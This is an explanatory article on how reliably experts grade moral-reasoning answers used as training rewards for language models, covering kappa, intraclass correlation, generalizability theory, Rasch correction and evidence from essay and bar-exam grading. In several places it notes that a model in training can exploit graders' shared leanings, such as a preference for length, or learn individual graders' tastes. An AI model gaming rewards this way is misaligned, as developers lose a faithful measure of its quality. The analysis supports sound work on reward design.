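# How reliably experts can grade open-ended moral reasoning used to train AI

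## What experts grade and how their agreement is measured

Companies train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. When the task is a sum or a computer program, software can calculate the reward by checking the result. Software can't check an answer about what someone ought to do in this way, so developers need human judgment, and for difficult questions they pay experts such as doctors, lawyers and philosophers to grade the answers. The quality of the rewards then depends on the quality of these grades, and experts often grade the same answer differently.

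Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should keep the promise she made to her father two years ago that she would never move him into a care home. He is 81 and has early dementia, and this month he has twice left the gas on.

Answer A tells her to keep him at home. It argues that he asked for the promise with exactly this decline in mind, so the decline alone cannot release her from it. It suggests that she ask him what he wants now and hire a carer for the mornings, but it gives no advice about the cooker. Answer B tells her to have the gas disconnected tonight, ask him what he wants from a care home, and find one this month. It has one sentence on the promise, which it treats as void.

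A moral philosopher and a hospital ethicist each score answers A and B from 1 to 5. The philosopher gives A a 4 and B a 2, while the ethicist gives A a 3 and B a 4. Both are grading carefully and could defend their scores at length.

### Three routes from a judgment to a reward

A developer can use the scores directly to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how highly an answer would be rated. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical scale, from 1 for a very poor answer to 5 for an excellent one. The philosopher's scores would push the chatbot towards A and the ethicist's towards B. Averaging gives A 3.5 and B 3, but A comes out ahead only because the philosopher put a wider gap between the answers than the ethicist did.

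According to Lambert, developers more commonly ask experts which of two answers is better. The expert may mark a strength of preference, from "A much better" to "B much better", though training often uses only which answer was preferred. Comparison has an advantage over scoring because an expert who is harsh on everything is harsh on both answers, so the ranking doesn't change. But it doesn't resolve the case of the woman with the promise, because her two experts disagree about which answer is better. Comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good, since both may be bad.

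The third route asks experts for a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, against which an LLM judge (a language model used to grade answers in place of a person) scores each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the simplest formula. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them. The philosopher and the ethicist might agree on three criteria and still weight them differently:

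| Criterion | Philosopher's weight | Ethicist's weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the promise still requires | 3 | 1 | met | not met |
| Asks what the father wants now | 2 | 2 | met | met |
| Removes the danger from the gas at once | 1 | 3 | not met | met |

Under the philosopher's rubric, A earns a reward of 5/6 (0.83) and B earns 3/6 (0.50). Under the ethicist's rubric, A earns 0.50 and B earns 0.83. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the experts' disagreement still affects the model, because it comes from the weights they chose.

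Rubrics seem to help the judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 34.8% when trained with human-written rubrics, compared with 23.9% when the judge simply rated answers from 1 to 10. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better in their main experiments than adding up fixed weights for the criteria. These experiments covered medicine and science, where a criterion can often name a fact that the answer must contain. It is unclear how well the method would work for moral questions, such as those about a broken promise.

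The routes can also be combined. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts grade a small sample of outputs, and the researchers turn those grades into a rubric for an LLM judge. The experiments covered search-query rewriting on one dataset. Because the rubric is based on so few expert grades, one grader's habits could affect every later reward.

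### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Some wrote ideal answers and some rated the safety of the model's answers. Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair". The company does not say whether it used these ratings as training rewards.

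The published role of outside experts at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is advisory. In January 2026, the company released a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, and reported that experts had commented on the text. Claude itself ranks possible answers for use in training. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes later discussions with philosophers, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions will inform the values it trains and the behaviour it tests, but it does not describe participants grading answers. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, one participant, the technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green, said the group was left wondering what to do with the information it had gathered.

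Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, comes closest to expert grading of moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a benchmark with rubrics that 53 experts in moral philosophy helped write, and lists training on those rubrics as a future direction.

None of these documents reports experts grading moral answers for use as training rewards, so none gives a scale, a number of graders per answer or a rate of agreement for such grades. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies do this work privately. In medicine, by contrast, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that HealthBench's public file holds 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers, enough for anyone to recalculate how far the physicians agreed. But human data is usually kept secret. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the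 methods used to collect it.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than who graded them, when or how. Validity is how well a score supports the way it is interpreted, in this case as a measure of the quality of moral reasoning. Agreement between experts bears mainly on reliability. If the philosopher and the ethicist both favored long answers, their scores would match closely but would measure length. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) note more generally, in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, that consistent raters can still be inaccurate if their judgments miss the quality of interest.

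Poor reliability limits validity, because a score that depends mostly on who gave it is a poor measure of the answer. Moral questions add a difficulty that spelling tests do not have, which is that experts can each grade accurately while grading different things. The philosopher may be grading whether the answer keeps a promise, and the ethicist whether it protects a vulnerable man. Adding a third expert would make the average score more stable but would not settle which of these it should measure.

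### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. Suppose the two experts now mark 100 answers to dilemmas of this sort as pass or fail:

| | Ethicist passes | Ethicist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosopher passes** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Philosopher fails** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa removes it:

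kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The philosopher passes 60% of answers and the ethicist 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer 30% of the time (0.60 × 0.50) and both would fail it 20% of the time (0.40 × 0.50), so chance agreement is 0.50. Their observed agreement is 0.80, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

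Now suppose the chatbot has improved and nearly every answer passes:

| | Ethicist passes | Ethicist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosopher passes** | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| **Philosopher fails** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Agreement has risen to 90%, but chance agreement has risen further, to 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa falls to 0.11. The table shows that both experts failed only one of the 11 answers that either of them failed. They barely agree on which answers are bad, which is a problem if the purpose of grading is to find those answers.

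Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate. For example, OpenAI's 71–77% agreement would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician had found half of the answers desirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each had found 80% desirable.

Comparing raw agreement with chance-corrected agreement can also mislead. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, reports 93.9% agreement between experts that the criteria in its rubrics were valid. When two experts judged whether answers met the criteria, their kappa was 0.589. The two figures come from different tasks, and only the kappa corrects for chance agreement. Experts may agree more readily on a rubric than on how to apply it, but the gap between these figures doesn't establish that.

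Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information on a scale from 1 to 5. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

The experts' one-point gap on Answer A counts as 1 and their two-point gap on Answer B counts as 4. Skewed scores lower weighted kappa too. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed human ratings of AI-written news summaries on a seven-point scale. For factual accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, yet weighted kappa was only 0.50. They attribute the low figure to the many scores of 7, but leave open whether the summaries were that good or the raters could not tell the levels apart. Either way, so many 7s give a developer little information about which summary to reward.

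The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely several graders' numerical scores for the same answers match. It divides the variation between answers by that variation plus the variation due to grading, and it has two main forms. Suppose the philosopher scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the ethicist scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The consistency form ignores the constant one-point difference and equals 1. The absolute-agreement form counts it as error and equals 0.77. A developer who only ranks answers can use the consistency form, provided that each grader scores every answer. If different experts score different answers, the one-point difference makes an answer's reward depend on who graded it. Generalizability theory also measures the variation due to cases and occasions.

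### How graders go wrong in a pattern

Some disagreement is random, and some follows a pattern specific to the grader. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower than other graders do. Halo occurs when one overall impression affects scores that should stay separate, as when the ethicist, alarmed about the gas, also marks Answer A down for clarity. Centrality is the habit of using only the middle of the scale, so that strong and weak answers both get a 3. Rater drift is a change over time in how a grader applies the same standard.

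Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model to look for severity and centrality (a tendency to score near the middle of the scale) among the 15 raters of the news summaries. The model treats the log-odds of one score over the next lower score as the quality of the summary, minus the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the rater and a threshold for that step of the scale. Most raters were close to average severity, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, one of whom also showed strong centrality. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. Large testing companies reduce the effect of such habits by using many trained, long-serving raters. AI developers often hire a few specialists for a short project, so one severe grader can shift a good share of the data. Drift is also easy to overlook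 because, as Lambert points out, the usual methods treat a long run of judgments by one person as independent, although preferences may shift along the way.

### Why verbal labels do not settle the matter

Researchers usually describe a kappa value with a word. On the best-known scale, which the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. The original MoReBench paper, *MOREBENCH* (2025), labels a kappa of 0.75 "excellent", though it is only "substantial" on their scale.

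Choosing one scale of verbal labels for kappa would not help much, because a label leaves out what a developer needs to know. In the first table above, kappa is 0.60, and the reward for one answer in five depends on which expert graded it. That may be tolerable if three experts grade each answer and the developer averages their scores, but much less so if one expert grades each answer once. Kappa between two individual graders is 0.60 in both cases.

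The label "moderate" also doesn't show whether the experts' disagreements lean in one direction. In the first table, the philosopher passes ten more answers than the ethicist does. If the four cells were 40, 10, 10 and 40, kappa would still be exactly 0.60, but the experts would pass equal numbers of answers and disagree equally often in each direction. Balanced disagreements like these partly cancel over many answers, but a consistent leaning towards leniency, length or one moral theory does not, and a model in training can learn to exploit it.

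## How generalizability theory separates the sources of disagreement

A kappa of 0.60 between the philosopher and the ethicist measures how much they disagree, but it doesn't show why. One may be stricter, they may value different things in an answer, or either might have given a different grade on another day. A developer can correct for strictness and can average out day-to-day variation by having each expert grade the answer several times, but repeated grading won't remove a difference in values, such as the greater weight the philosopher gives to promises.

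Generalizability theory is a statistical method for separating the causes of disagreement. The older approach, classical test theory, treats each score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error term into parts and estimates the size of each. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the method in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). *Generalizability Theory* (2001), by the measurement researcher Robert Brennan, is a later book-length account.

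### Choosing what counts as error

A developer first decides what the scores should tell apart, here the answers, and then lists the grading conditions they would accept as interchangeable. A set of such conditions, for instance all acceptable graders, is called a facet. This choice can't be derived from the statistics. In Brennan's instructional module, also titled *Generalizability Theory* (1992), one investigator accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as graders of essays. Another might want high school teachers and have little use for the first investigator's results.

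For moral answers, whether disagreement counts as error depends heavily on which graders the developer would accept. If either the philosopher or the ethicist would do, their disagreement about the woman's promise is error, because the reward depends on which of them graded the answer. If the developer wants the judgment of hospital ethicists in particular, the philosopher's score measures something else rather than being a noisy measure of that judgment. The developer could also treat a particular panel as fixed, meaning that no other graders would do. The panel's stable disagreements then become part of what the average score measures, and the reliability figure rises. Brennan shows the same effect in a hypothetical writing test, where treating the essay prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The scores are the same, but the higher figure applies only to those prompts.

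Some people object to calling disagreement between graders "error." Brown (2007), in *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*, quotes the writing scholar Edward White, who argued that differences of opinion about an essay bring graders closer to an accurate evaluation than agreement would. Averaging the scores of a varied panel addresses much of this objection, because every opinion counts toward the result. But a reward based on a single grader's score leaves out the other opinions, whether or not the disagreement is called error.

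### Answers and graders

Suppose every grader scores every answer once. The model for the score that grader g gives to answer a is:

X(a,g) = μ + ν(a) + ν(g) + ν(ag,e)

Here μ is the overall average, ν(a) is how far the answer lies above or below it, and ν(g) is the grader's leniency or severity. The last term, ν(ag,e), is whatever remains. It mixes the grader's particular liking for that answer with every influence that nobody recorded. The theory treats these effects as uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

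σ²(X) = σ²(a) + σ²(g) + σ²(ag,e)

Each term on the right is a variance component, and a study that estimates them is a G-study. The usual estimates come from an analysis of variance. With n(a) answers and n(g) graders:

σ²(ag,e) = MS(ag)

σ²(a) = [MS(a) − MS(ag)] / n(g)

σ²(g) = [MS(g) − MS(ag)] / n(a)

MS stands for mean square. MS(a) is the variance of the answers' average scores multiplied by the number of graders, MS(g) is the variance of the graders' average scores multiplied by the number of answers, and MS(ag) is the variation left after removing both sets of averages. For the four answers to which the philosopher gave 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the ethicist gave 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean squares are 3.33, 2 and 0. The components are therefore 1.67 for answers, 0.5 for graders and 0 for the remainder, so the two graders differ only in severity.

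A D-study uses these components to project how reliable the average of n graders would be. Averaging divides each error component by n. Relative error variance contains only the error that can change the order of the answers, while absolute error variance includes severity as well:

σ²(δ) = σ²(ag,e) / n

σ²(Δ) = [σ²(g) + σ²(ag,e)] / n

Each has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(a) / [σ²(a) + σ²(δ)]

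dependability coefficient = σ²(a) / [σ²(a) + σ²(Δ)]

For one grader and the four answers above, the generalizability coefficient is 1 and the dependability coefficient is 0.77. These are the two forms of the intraclass correlation from the previous section. The generalizability coefficient applies when the same graders score all the answers and only the ranking matters. The dependability coefficient applies when a score has to mean the same thing whoever gave it, as with a pass mark, or when different graders score different answers. Much expert grading of AI answers may be split among graders in this way, since a developer with thousands of answers can rarely have every grader score all of them.

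Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with three human graders. Kishore simulated the data, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about how real graders behave. In it, 120 learners of English write to a professor asking for more time, and each grader scores every request from 0 to 5. The components are 0.871 for answers, 0.145 for graders and 0.391 for the interaction and residual. For one grader the generalizability coefficient is:

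0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69

For the mean of three graders it is:

0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/3) = 0.87

The same formulas give the rest of this table. The last column is the square root of the absolute error variance.

| Graders per answer | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
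| 5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

With one grader, the typical error is almost three-quarters of a point on a six-level scale. Three graders reduce it to 0.42 points, but adding two more reduces it by less than 0.1.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which is older than generalizability theory, describes the same gain. Call the reliability of one grader ρ₁, so that ρ₁ = σ²(a) / [σ²(a) + σ²(ag,e)]. For k graders:

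ρₖ = σ²(a) / [σ²(a) + σ²(ag,e)/k] = kσ²(a) / [kσ²(a) + σ²(ag,e)]

Dividing the top and bottom by σ²(a) + σ²(ag,e) turns σ²(a) into ρ₁ and σ²(ag,e) into 1 − ρ₁, which leaves:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

With ρ₁ = 0.69 and k = 3, this gives 0.87 again. The mean of enough graders can be reliable even when each grader is far less reliable than this. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.37 for one rater of learners' spoken fluency, but 0.98 for the mean of 80 raters, as Spearman-Brown predicts.

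### Adding occasions and cases

The remainder in Kishore's example, 0.391, could consist of stable differences in taste or of reactions that would not recur. To separate them, the same graders have to score the same answers again, which adds occasions as a facet:

X(a,g,o) = μ + ν(a) + ν(g) + ν(o) + ν(ag) + ν(ao) + ν(go) + ν(ago,e)

If the philosopher would still prefer Answer A next month, that preference belongs to ν(ag). A grader who is harsher in the afternoon than in the morning adds to ν(go), as does a grader whose severity drifts over time. If a news story about care homes made every grader think better of Answer A for a week, the change would belong to ν(ao). One grader's passing reaction to one answer belongs to ν(ago,e).

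Whether repeated grading is worth paying for depends on how much of the disagreement comes from graders' stable tastes and how much from passing variation in their judgments. If each accounts for half of the 0.391, asking one grader twice halves only the passing part and gives a coefficient of 0.75, while asking two graders once each halves both parts and gives 0.82. If all of it were stable taste, a second grade from the same person would add nothing. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), Brennan notes that few studies include more than one occasion, because of the cost. In those that do, a change of occasion often brings different graders or subtle changes in the rubric or training, which makes drift difficult to isolate.

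Cases need a change in what the scores are meant to tell apart. An answer about the father with dementia can't also be an answer to another dilemma, but a chatbot can answer both. If the aim is to compare chatbots, or versions of one chatbot, then the system (s) takes the place of the answer and the case (c) becomes a facet alongside the grader:

σ²(δ) = σ²(sc)/n(c) + σ²(sg)/n(g) + σ²(scg,e)/[n(c)n(g)]

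σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(c)/n(c) + σ²(g)/n(g) + σ²(cg)/[n(c)n(g)]

Each component is divided by the number of cases, the number of graders, or both, depending on which letters it contains. The component σ²(sc) is large when one chatbot does better on promises and another does better on confidentiality. The same rule applies to a design with systems, cases, graders and occasions, which has 15 components.

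In tests of people, this interaction with the task is often the largest source of error. Brennan reports a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks and three raters scored each one from 0 to 4. The variance component was 0.298 for students and 0.493 for the interaction of students and tasks. The components for rater severity and for raters' interactions with students or tasks were all 0.003 or less. Five tasks with three raters gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82, even though each student received ten scores instead of fifteen. Köroğlu (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Open-Ended Exams*, found a similar pattern among 76 university students, although with only two raters. The interaction of students and questions accounted for 30.7% of the variance, and rater severity for 1.5%.

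Raters can agree closely on one case even when their scores generalize poorly to others. Brennan's components imply that two raters scoring the same science task would correlate at about 0.84, but the coefficient for generalizing from one of those scores to other tasks and raters is only 0.32. Similarly, experts could agree closely about a chatbot's advice on the gas cooker, but their scores would still be weak evidence of how it handles other dilemmas.

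Graders of moral reasoning may contribute more error than these raters did. Brennan attributes the small rater components to well-defined rubrics and good training, and notes that studies in 1912 and 1913 found a wide range of grades for the same schoolwork. Most moral dilemmas also lack the agreed result that a practical science task has.

The Spearman-Brown formula no longer works when a test has more than one facet, such as prompts and raters. In Brennan's hypothetical writing test, three prompts and two raters give a reliability of 0.74. The formula predicts 0.85 if the number of prompts doubles, but the correct projection is 0.82, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the error from raters' stable disagreements about which writers are better. The gap is larger in Brown's study of a real placement test taken by 6,875 students. Two ratings of the same essay correlated at 0.51, from which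 Spearman-Brown projects 0.81 for four ratings. But each student's four ratings covered two essays on different topics, and Brown's estimate from the correlations among all four was 0.74.

### How closely a model can match noisy grades

Unreliable grades also limit how well a reward model or an LLM judge can appear to perform. Write the observed score as X = T + E, where T is the average score the answer would get over all acceptable graders and E is error. Let P be any prediction whose mistakes are unrelated to E. Then:

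corr(P, X) = cov(P, T) / [σ(P)σ(X)] = corr(P, T) × σ(T)/σ(X) = corr(P, T) × √ρ

The last step holds because reliability, ρ, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. A correlation can't exceed 1, so corr(P, X) can't exceed √ρ. In Kishore's example, the ceiling is √0.69 = 0.83 against one grader and √0.87 = 0.93 against the mean of three.

A model could agree with a human grader more closely than two graders agree with each other, though developers sometimes treat agreement between graders as the upper limit. If two graders are equally noisy, their scores correlate at ρ₁, which is 0.69 here, because both scores contain error. A perfect model's correlation with the grades is lowered only by error in the grades. The fair target for a model that is as good as one more grader lies between these two levels, and is √(0.69 × 0.87), or 0.77, against the mean of three graders.

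Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, proves that a perfect predictor reaches √ρ. Almost the same limit applies to quadratic weighted kappa when the model's scores match the average and spread of the human scores. On a widely used set of student essays with eight prompts, weighted kappa between two human raters averaged 0.754 and the ceiling averaged 0.926. The best model reached 0.817, though on slightly different target scores. On a second set, essays by learners of English, the human raters agreed less (0.501), but the ceiling was still 0.816. Both problems would have seemed solved if human agreement were taken as the limit.

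The ceiling holds only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the graders' mistakes. If the same three people grade the training answers and the test answers, a model can learn their personal tastes and exceed the ceiling without judging any better. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) offers a version of the ceiling for data in which the number of grades varies from answer to answer.

### Correcting for severe graders

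The component σ²(g) shows how much graders differ in severity, but not which grader is severe. For that, researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, with which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted the ratings of news summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that rater j gives score k to answer n on criterion i. The terms on the right are, in order, the quality, difficulty, severity and threshold introduced earlier. Suppose an average grader is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. A grader one unit more severe has odds of e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, of giving the 4 rather than the 3, which is about a 27% chance if those are the only possible scores. The model adjusts for severity when it estimates θ, so a 3 from a harsh grader can count for as much as a 4 from a lenient one.

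The thresholds can also reveal a badly designed scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.758, so an agreement statistic alone would not have shown that the response options didn't work as rising steps. The thresholds showed this because they were out of order.

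Correcting for graders' severity requires overlap in the answers they score. If the philosopher and the ethicist never score the same answer and no other graders link their work, a developer can't tell whether low scores come from a harsh grader or weak answers. *Does Sparseness Matter?* notes that it is common for only a small share of the raters to score each performance, but that there has been relatively little research on how well either method detects rater problems in such designs.

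Correcting for severity also doesn't settle the woman's question, because her two experts would still prefer different answers. In Kishore's example, perfect correction would raise one grader's dependability from 0.62 to about 0.69, but the interaction and residual variance of 0.391 would remain. The two methods work best together, as Kishore recommends, with generalizability theory to plan the grading and Rasch measurement to find the graders who need attention.

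### Few graders and shared errors

Variance components are estimates, and they can be very imprecise when there are only a few graders. Kishore's simulation also includes scores from three LLM judges, a use of the theory that *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) tried on real exam essays. In the simulation, the estimated component for the judges' severity is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate of how much experts in general differ in severity would be just as uncertain if it came from three human experts. The component for the interaction between answers and judges has a much narrower interval, 0.126 to 0.191, because all 120 answers contribute to it. But that precision assumes that the judges are a fair sample of all acceptable judges. Scores from three philosophers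 in one department could produce a narrow interval and still be a poor guide to how ethicists or clergy would grade.

Errors that all graders share are harder to deal with, because the theory counts them as real differences between answers. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the LLM scores and then ran the usual checks. The average score across three models and four prompt wordings had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human score. Yet for every extra 9.5 words, the LLM score rose by 0.23 points more than the human score did. This bias raised the variance between answers to 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the human scores, which made the LLM scores look more reliable. Kishore detected the bias by testing whether the gap between LLM and human scores grew with length. This test would have missed the bias if the human graders had favored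 long answers just as much.

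## How far graders of legal and ethics essays agree

Kishore's graders were simulated, but researchers have also measured how far real people agree when they grade essays. Law and ethics are the subjects closest to advice about a promise and a gas cooker. Law students have to argue from a set of facts to a conclusion that other lawyers might reject, and ethics students have to weigh considerations that support different conclusions. Published correlations between two graders range from 0.31 to 0.98, partly because some graders received more guidance than others before they began.

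### Fifty-three readers without a rubric

The low figure comes from *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study by the Educational Testing Service in the United States. The researchers gave 300 papers by first-year college students to 53 distinguished readers from six fields: college English teaching, social science, natural science, writing and editing, law, and business. The readers had no rubric, and the researchers wanted to see what differences of opinion exist when nobody controls the grading.

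The readers chose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. No paper received fewer than five. These figures slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single eccentric one can add another grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between pairs of readers, which doesn't have this problem, was 0.31. That is low for papers by students whose ability varied widely, since large differences between papers should make it easier for readers to rank them in the same order.

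If we take 0.31 as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a projected reliability of 0.80 for the average grade of about nine readers per paper, 0.90 for about 20, and 0.96 for all 53. So the readers shared a standard, but one reader's grade was a poor measure of it.

More than half of the variation in grades was either random or due to individual readers' preferences. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found some agreement about the papers' general merit, along with five "schools of thought" that valued different things. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. The schools did not closely match the readers' professions. On average, readers in each field, including law, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. Similarly, a developer who hires only philosophers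 may not get a single grading standard.

Readers don't always disagree this much. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 English essays. It also found three possible schools of thought among the readers, but these were weak enough to have arisen by chance. The 1961 figure is best read as the result of experts from different fields grading without guidance.

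Diederich later turned the five factors into a weighted scale with eight criteria, which researchers used for more than two decades. Critics, including Haswell in earlier work, complained that studies like this one reduced the judgment of writing to a few standard categories. Haswell now thinks this criticism is partly unfair to Diederich, who meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers discuss their differences. A rubric raises agreement whether it restricts graders to standard categories or helps them discuss their differences, but only the discussion gives them a reason to explain why they disagreed. A developer who sees only the final scores can't tell which way the graders used the rubric.

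### How bar examiners grade essays

People usually have to pass a bar exam to practise law in the United States, and bar examiners have spent decades trying to make essay grades consistent. Many states use tests written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit. Its Uniform Bar Examination has a multiple-choice test worth half the score, six 30-minute essays worth 30%, and two 90-minute performance tests worth 20%, in which examinees complete a lawyer's task such as drafting a memo. The states grade the written answers themselves.

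Gundersen (2016), who was NCBE's director of test operations, describes a process that starts long before the exam and takes at least two years. The people who write each question also write a detailed discussion of the legal issues it raises, to guide graders. The weekend after the exam, graders can attend a workshop where they read real answers, grade them and explain their grades to one another. Anyone whose grade looks like an outlier can expect to defend it. The discussion sometimes leads NCBE to refine the grading materials or change the weights.

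The graders of a question then calibrate their standards before they start on the main pile. Gundersen (2015) recommends that everyone grade the same ten or more papers, compare grades and settle the differences, then repeat this with a second set and, if necessary, a third. When there are hundreds or thousands of papers, supervisors can slip the same few papers into every grader's pile to check that they still agree.

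Most states have graded bar exam essays relative to one another. On the usual scale from 1 to 6, the best answers in the pile get a 6 and the weakest get a 1, however good or bad the pile is overall. This keeps a harsh grader from giving everyone a low score. It also works against centrality, because graders have to use the whole scale. A 2003 column in The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, describes a law professor who graded answers to three essay questions from 0 to 6 without using the whole scale. Nobody received a 0, a 5 or a 6, and nearly all the grades were 2, 3 or 4. When everyone gets nearly the same grade on an essay, it has little effect on how examinees rank.

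Relative grades have an obvious weakness, which is that a 6 from a weak group may be worth less than a 4 from a strong one. Bar examiners deal with this by scaling the written scores to the multiple-choice test, whose scores NCBE adjusts so that they mean the same thing from one exam to the next. The total written score gets the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores in that state:

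scaled score = M + (written score − W) × S(M) / S(W)

M and W are the state's average multiple-choice and written scores, and S(M) and S(W) are their standard deviations. Suppose the written scores average 28 with a standard deviation of 6, and the multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. An examinee with a written score of 34 is one standard deviation above average, so they get a scaled score of 155.

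Scaling doesn't change the order of the written scores within a state, so it can't correct the score of an examinee whose answer the grader ranked too low. It also requires stable scores that correlate with the written ones, which the bar exam gets from its multiple-choice section. A developer who collects relative grades of moral advice has no such test to scale them to, and so can't easily tell whether the top-ranked answer is good or only the best of a bad group.

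### Graders and questions as separate sources of error

Case (2008), in *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores*, used data from nine jurisdictions to estimate how reliable the written scores were. Six essays written by NCBE had a reliability of 0.67, and six essays written locally had 0.63. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of a single essay:

ρ₁ = ρₖ / [k − (k − 1)ρₖ] = 0.67 / (6 − 5 × 0.67) = 0.25

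A single local essay has a reliability of 0.22. Case calls 0.90 the industry standard for scores used to make decisions. To reach it, an exam would need 27 NCBE essays (13.5 hours of writing) or 32 local ones (16 hours). In practice, examiners avoid such long exams by combining the essays with the multiple-choice test, which had a reliability of 0.90 by itself.

Scores from longer written exams are more reliable. Albanese (2016) reports the reliability of the whole written part, which had eight scores per examinee. It averaged 0.73 across 14 jurisdictions in July 2015 and 0.72 across 17 jurisdictions in February 2016, when it ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. Jurisdictions differed in their grading scales, in how many people graded each paper and in whether the graders calibrated on common papers. The range can't be attributed to grading alone, because the examinees also differed, and reliability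 is lower in a group of similar ability even if the grading is equally careful.

The 0.25 is low partly because graders disagree and partly because an examinee may know negligence law well and contract law badly, so it does not measure agreement between two graders of the same essay. If each question has its own grader, the two causes can't be separated, because a change of question is always a change of grader.

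Klein and Hart (*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, 1968) put the same one-hour question into the contracts final at 16 law schools. Each professor sent in five answers, and all 16 professors graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58, and the average of the 16 grades had a reliability of 0.96. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same reliability for the average of Diederich's 53 readers. Reaching 0.80 would take three of these professors or nine of Diederich's readers.

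The professors' expertise accounted for only part of their agreement. Klein and Hart also asked two laymen to grade the answers, and the laymen's average grade correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. With an ICC of 0.58, a single professor's grades would correlate at about 0.74 with the average of the other fifteen. The two laymen together were therefore not very far behind one professor, perhaps because anyone could see some of what the professors rewarded, such as length.

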